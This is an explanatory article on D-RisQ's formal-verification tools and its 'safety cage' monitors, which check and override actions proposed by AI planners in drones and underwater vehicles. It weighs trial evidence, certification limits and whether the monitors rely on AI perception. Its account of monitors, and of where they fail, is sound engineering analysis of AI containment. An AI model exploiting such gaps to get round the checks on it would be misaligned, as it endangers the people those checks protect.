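At the Farnborough launch, D-RisQ claimed there was "no equivalent product set available commercially". The version of the announcement published by Aviation Defence Universe (2024) attributes a quotation about savings of up to 80 per cent to Tudor, but it also contains a drafting note, evidently meant for D-RisQ, suggesting that "any of your other founders" could be the speaker instead. The quotation is therefore better treated as company marketing than as Tudor's own words.

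Other companies sold tools for parts of the job. MathWorks' *Simulink Code Inspector* describes a product that compares automatically generated code with its Simulink model and produces reports for DO-178 certification, much as CLawZ does. According to the company's *MATLAB and Simulink for Verification and Validation*, its Polyspace Code Prover can prove that C code is free of certain errors, such as overflow and division by zero. Customers could also buy CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of its own correctness, for the step that Fever addresses. D-RisQ's claim is more plausible if it refers to a single set of tools that covers every step, but its own set probably lacked a finished Fever.

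A different kind of competition appeared in October 2026. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reported that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, had used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Like Fever, this work dealt with compiled code. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) gives the example of a proof that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

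This task differs from D-RisQ's. Almost any program should be free of memory errors, so nobody has to work out a separate requirement for each library. A battery charger could have no memory errors and still charge a frozen battery. To rule that out, engineers need a requirement about temperature and a proof that the software meets it.

Even so, the result matters for D-RisQ's business. In 2022 Tudor presented the tools partly as an answer to a shortage of skilled people, and that argument is weaker if an AI model can write proofs on this scale. Specialised proof tools may lose their advantage faster than the need for precise requirements declines. For example, an engineer who asked Claude to prove the charger safe would still have to define "too cold".

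## Autonomous vehicles and the containment of AI

Many autonomous vehicles use AI components trained on examples, so there is often no precise requirement for D-RisQ's tools to check. D-RisQ leaves such a component unverified and puts a small, conventional program between it and the motors. This program is called a *safety cage* or, in Tudor's more recent writing, a safety monitor. It checks each action the AI proposes and replaces any that would be unsafe.

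### Early work on unmanned aircraft

D-RisQ began its first known vehicle project in early 2013 with Blue Bear Systems Research, a British drone developer. The two companies wanted to develop and certify a vehicle with "entry level autonomy", using the model checker FDR. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority provided some oversight. The University of Oxford described the project when it was six months old, so its account covers the project's aims but not its outcome.

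American military money also supported D-RisQ's methods through HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme to make military vehicles harder to hack, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. According to Oxford, HACMS paid for most of the development of FDR3, a complete rewrite of the model checker. The proposal was to extend D-RisQ's technology to groups of autonomous systems that work together, which have far more combined states than a single vehicle. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *List of Papers and Articles published via the SCSC* includes a 2019 paper on verifying swarms by O'Halloran, Tudor and William Simmonds.

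Oxford does not mention any vehicle that ran software verified by D-RisQ under HACMS. Another team in the programme worked on the aircraft software itself, developing tools for building drone software that is provably secure against many kinds of cyber-attack (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018).

### Tudor's case against relying on human oversight

In his 2022 interview with Easy Engineering, Tudor said that developers of autonomous systems deal with the problem of trust by having people watch over them. He called this "a costly and non-scalable way of doing business". A company that needs one supervisor per drone has to hire a thousand of them to fly a thousand drones. Tudor said that most developers use AI in some form and think it would be too hard and expensive to earn trust through software. He argued that D-RisQ's tools make it affordable to put verified, deterministic software around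 the AI. (Deterministic software always responds in the same way to the same sequence of inputs.)

In his May 2025 article for the Safety-Critical Systems Club, Tudor adds a safety argument: a drone will lose contact with the ground at some point. The operator can then warn the authorities but can't control what the aircraft does next, so its behaviour depends on the software on board. Tudor thinks developers concentrate too much on what a vehicle can do, and that they also need to show it won't do things nobody wants and describe what happens when something goes wrong.

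The argument about lost contact is the stronger one. Having one person watch ten drones makes supervision cheaper, but that person still can't help a drone that has lost its radio link. Neither argument shows that people are unnecessary while the link works, since a supervisor may notice a danger that the software's developers never considered. Tudor concludes cautiously that drones "may be able to operate unsupervised" if regulators accept his approach, the software is affordable, and engineers solve the other reliability problems.

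He is firmer about AI, which he says has no place in a safety-critical system without a monitor, because people can only be "maybe 95% confident" in it. He gives no source for this figure, but its exact value hardly matters because aviation targets are so strict. For large drones that fly out of sight and near people, he cites European limits of one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours, or per 100 million in the highest-risk operations. A vision system that misjudged one scene in twenty and looked at a new scene every minute would average three mistakes an hour. To meet even the less strict limit, no more than one in 30 million of those mistakes could be catastrophic.

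O'Halloran has also argued that the duty to verify software against its requirements limits how far anyone can certify machine learning. A requirement such as "the system shall recognise divers" is easy to write, but nobody can define a diver in terms of camera pixels precisely enough to prove that a neural network always meets it.

EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are still drafting their joint guidance for certifying machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324/ARP6983. A different committee wrote DO-333.

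### How a safety cage works

Tudor bases his approach on a short passage in DO-178C that has not changed since the 1992 version. It allows a developer to protect against a function's failure by monitoring the function directly. The monitor must be independent and able to detect faults at the required level of integrity. Tudor argues that the rest of the drone can then use ordinary commercial components, so only the monitor has to meet the most expensive standards.

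An invented example shows the principle. An underwater robot is inspecting a pond, and its AI planner wants to move towards a wall at 0.5 metres per second. Twice a second, the cage goes through these steps:

1. It reads the distance to the wall from the sonar and subtracts the sonar's largest possible error, say 0.2 metres.
2. It calculates the space the robot needs. The robot will travel 0.25 metres before the next check. If it then brakes at 0.25 metres per second squared, it needs another 0.5² / (2 × 0.25) = 0.5 metres to stop.
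3. If there is enough space, the cage passes the planner's command to the motors. If not, it brakes.

The rule is therefore:

    Permit the move if:  reading - 0.2  ≥  0.25 + 0.5

| Check | Sonar reading | Wall may be as close as | Space needed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 m | 1.10 m | 0.75 m | permit |
| 2 | 1.05 m | 0.85 m | 0.75 m | permit |
| 3 | 0.80 m | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | brake |

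At the third check, the robot has at least 0.6 metres left and needs 0.5 metres to stop. The rule works because the cage permits a move only if the robot could still brake safely at the next check. An engineer can prove this without knowing how the planner chooses its commands.

The proof assumes the sonar is never wrong by more than 0.2 metres. If the sonar cannot detect a thin cable, the cage will let the robot hit it. The rule also assumes that the wall stays still and that the brakes always work equally well. A strong current or an oncoming vehicle could leave the robot too little distance to stop.

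The cage also needs a safe action to substitute. A robot in a pond can usually just stop, but a fixed-wing drone that stops in mid-air will fall. Tudor writes that a monitor "cannot simply block actions" and that designing the alternatives takes considerable thought. Sometimes there may be no good alternative. A drone with a failing battery might have only a road and a school playground within reach, and the cage can select the less dangerous one only if its designers have provided for that choice.

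Other groups use similar designs. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests on small drones, in which software independent of the unassured autopilot assessed risks during the flight and could start a contingency action by itself or through the pilot. So D-RisQ's claim to be distinctive rests more on how easily a cage can be verified than on the idea of a cage.

### The underwater trials

D-RisQ's best-documented vehicle project was Autonomous Aquatic Inspection and Intervention (A2I2), which began in January 2019 with government funding. Its consortium built small hovering underwater vehicles for use in nuclear storage ponds and offshore. The Robot Report's *A2I2 underwater robot is successful in U.K. consortium trials* (2020) describes the partners' roles. Rovco led the project and supplied the vision and mapping systems, some of which used machine learning. Forth, an engineering company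 in Cumbria, added sonar for avoiding obstacles, and the University of Manchester worked on wireless communication. Thales and the National Oceanography Centre also took part. D-RisQ wrote the decision-making software, including a "last response engine" to prevent collisions.

The first nuclear trial took place in August 2020. Forth's *Pioneering autonomous underwater survey robot showcased in live demonstration* reports on the second, in a tank of 1.2 million litres. The vehicle moved by itself, avoided collisions, found objects on the floor and sent back images. Steven Martin of Sellafield, the nuclear site, said this was the furthest anyone had got towards what Sellafield needed. This is useful testimony from a potential customer, though it concerns the whole system rather than D-RisQ's part in particular.

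Tudor said D-RisQ had shown it could quickly change how the software behaved and add new sensors. He also said that the company's safety summary complied with all the nuclear regulations, and that D-RisQ had presented it to Sellafield and the Office for Nuclear Regulation "to have a look at", which does not amount to the regulator's approval. He hoped to develop a fully integrated vehicle for one of Sellafield's ponds within a couple of months.

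After the main project finished in early 2021, Rovco, D-RisQ and the National Oceanography Centre spent another six months on offshore demonstrations. Drone Major's *Autonomous Aquatic Inspection and Intervention*, which is evidently D-RisQ's own account, says the company adapted the software in less than two weeks. Its engineers wrote the new requirements in Kapture and reviewed them by hand with Rovco. They then drew a design in Simulink, verified it against the requirements and generated the code automatically.

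At a test site in Blyth, a qualified operator of underwater vehicles tried to steer one into obstacles. The software stopped him every time, and he said it was "like skidding on glass". The team took the vehicle offshore the next day, and D-RisQ says the software worked perfectly throughout.

The account does not give the number of attempts. Even a hundred attempts without a collision would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 3 per cent. The proof was also incomplete. D-RisQ had verified the design, but it had not formally verified the C code, because CLawZ was unfinished, or the executable, because it had no tool for that. It planned to use CLawZ and a tool for the executable on two later subsea projects, SEAMless and Demeter.

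In the 2022 interview, Tudor said that D-RisQ had built safety cages for AI-based systems and shown that they met "the needs of the safety regimes". The underwater trials do not establish that they did, because the vehicle ran code that nobody had formally verified.

### A monitor that depends on AI

In May 2023, D-RisQ and Deep Vision, a company in Nova Scotia, won a Canadian-British competition for technology to help uncrewed vessels navigate. According to the Atlantic Canada Opportunities Agency's *Ocean Tech Challenge winners will combine Canadian and UK ingenuity* (2023), each winning team received 250,000 Canadian dollars to build and demonstrate its proposal. D-RisQ would use its tools to produce a safety monitor that relied on Deep Vision's perception system to detect obstacles.

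Deep Vision's chief executive, Alan Parslow, described the company's technology as AI that runs on the vessel itself. The company had done a lot of work on recognising marine mammals, especially the North Atlantic right whale, in camera images. The safety monitor would therefore depend on the same kind of component it is supposed to contain. If the camera system misses a floating log, the monitor receives no obstacle to avoid, and even a fully verified program steers the vessel into the log.

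Engineers can reduce this risk by adding radar, which has different weaknesses from a camera, or by making the vessel slow down in fog. They can also have the monitor avoid every object, however the AI classifies it. None of these measures helps if all the sensors miss something. A cage is more convincing when safety depends on simple measurements, such as distance or battery charge, than when it depends on identifying an object.

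Easy Engineering's later interview with D-RisQ says that the company's software "significantly contributes" to the vessel's safe operation. It does not describe any trials.

### Rules that are hard to make exact

An autonomous ship must also obey the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. According to the introduction to the 2022 interview, D-RisQ had assured compliance with these and with SERA, the European rules of the air.

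It's hard to know what a proof of compliance with the COLREGs would mean. According to the shipping news site MarineLink, the rules don't define "risk of collision" or a "safe distance", whereas software needs numbers. If engineers decided that there is a risk of collision whenever two vessels will pass within 500 metres of each other, Modelworks could check that a design follows this definition, but not that a court would accept it. That distance might be far too cautious in a busy harbour and too short in front of a fast tanker.

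Two rules can also appear to conflict. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* discusses the case of the *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra 1*, two ships that collided near a narrow channel. One rule covers ships whose paths cross, and another covers ships in narrow channels. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court had to decide which applied.

*Resolving Legal Ambiguities* (2025) proposes a way to handle such problems. It arranges the regulations in a tree of rules with different priorities, and uses logic to resolve conflicts and choose a single manoeuvre. The system reproduced experts' decisions in three scenarios, including a crossing in a narrow channel, and recorded its reasoning. Three scenarios are a small test, but they show that engineers can turn at least some of these judgements into rules. A company could then use D-RisQ's tools to prove that its software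 follows one stated interpretation of the COLREGs, which is a weaker claim than compliance with the regulations themselves.

In *Maritime Autonomy*, Tudor (2026) argues that nobody can currently turn autonomous vessels into a business that scales. He proposes a way ahead that he expects some people to find radical and others necessary, but he does not describe it in the abstract.

### Replanning on board

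A cage can keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If a fallen pipe blocks the pond robot's route, the cage will stop the robot every time it approaches the pipe, and somebody will have to plan another route. In *Robust AI Planning*, O'Halloran, Whittaker and Tudor (2025) address this problem of persistence, their term for the vehicle's ability to carry on with its task safely.

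In this sense of AI planning, engineers describe a task in a formal language, and a program called a solver searches for a series of actions that would complete it. This doesn't require a trained neural network. The number of possibilities can be enormous. A robot with 20 places to inspect can visit them in about 2.4 quintillion orders. Solvers use rules of thumb to avoid examining them all, but may then fail to return any plan. They can also need a lot of memory and processing power, so operators often run them in the cloud before a mission. This doesn't work when a vehicle is underwater with a poor connection and has only a few seconds to decide what to do.

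O'Halloran and his co-authors propose generating a specialised planner for each type of task, such as pond inspection, and putting it on dedicated hardware. They say this makes real-time replanning possible, and they combine the planner with safety assurance.

They describe this as a "potential solution", and their abstract reports no timings or trials. D-RisQ had claimed more in the later Easy Engineering interview, which predates the paper, saying it had already developed a "robust, verified means of real-time replanning" on board a vehicle.

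Even a vehicle with a fast planner can be unsafe. Chrpa et al. (2024) point out that a vehicle that waits for something to go wrong before it replans may come to harm in the meantime, as when a ship runs over an underwater vehicle. D-RisQ's combination of a planner and a cage partly addresses this problem, because the cage can protect the vehicle while the planner works. But the cage still needs a safe action to take, and stopping is not safe if the vehicle is in the path of a ship.

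### Drones for the railway and tools for SMD

There is less evidence about D-RisQ's work in the air. In the later interview, the company said that tests on unmanned aircraft with Callen-Lenz, an aviation company, had been as successful as the underwater trials. It did not identify the aircraft, explain what they had to do or say which software it had verified.

Tudor gives more detail about a drone project for Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. Drone Major, which published D-RisQ's account of the underwater trials, also led this project. D-RisQ wrote an independent safety monitor, using processes designed to meet DO-333. According to Tudor, the monitor intervenes if the drone leaves its planned track, its battery runs low, its communications fail or one of its navigation systems becomes too inaccurate. These conditions are fairly simple to measure, so a safety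 cage suits this drone better than it suits a vessel that has to recognise obstacles by camera. Tudor doesn't say how often the monitor intervened or whether it ever did so unnecessarily.

In April 2026, D-RisQ announced that SMD had chosen its tools for a programme to develop autonomous underwater vehicles. SMD employs more than 300 people near Newcastle and specialises in remotely operated vehicles, including cable-laying equipment. D-RisQ helped with the initial specification and design, then supplied the tools for SMD to continue the work.

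This is a more demanding test of the tools than A2I2, where D-RisQ's own specialists wrote and verified the software. D-RisQ's business depends on whether other companies' engineers can do the same. Mark Collins, SMD's innovation director, said in D-RisQ's press release that the tools were helping the team "move faster, without compromising on safety or reliability", but his statement includes no figures. ADS Advance's *SMD selects D-RisQ to advance autonomous systems* (2026) repeated the announcement in May with few changes. Tudor said he looked forward to seeing the results "in the water soon", which suggests that SMD had not yet tested the software at sea.
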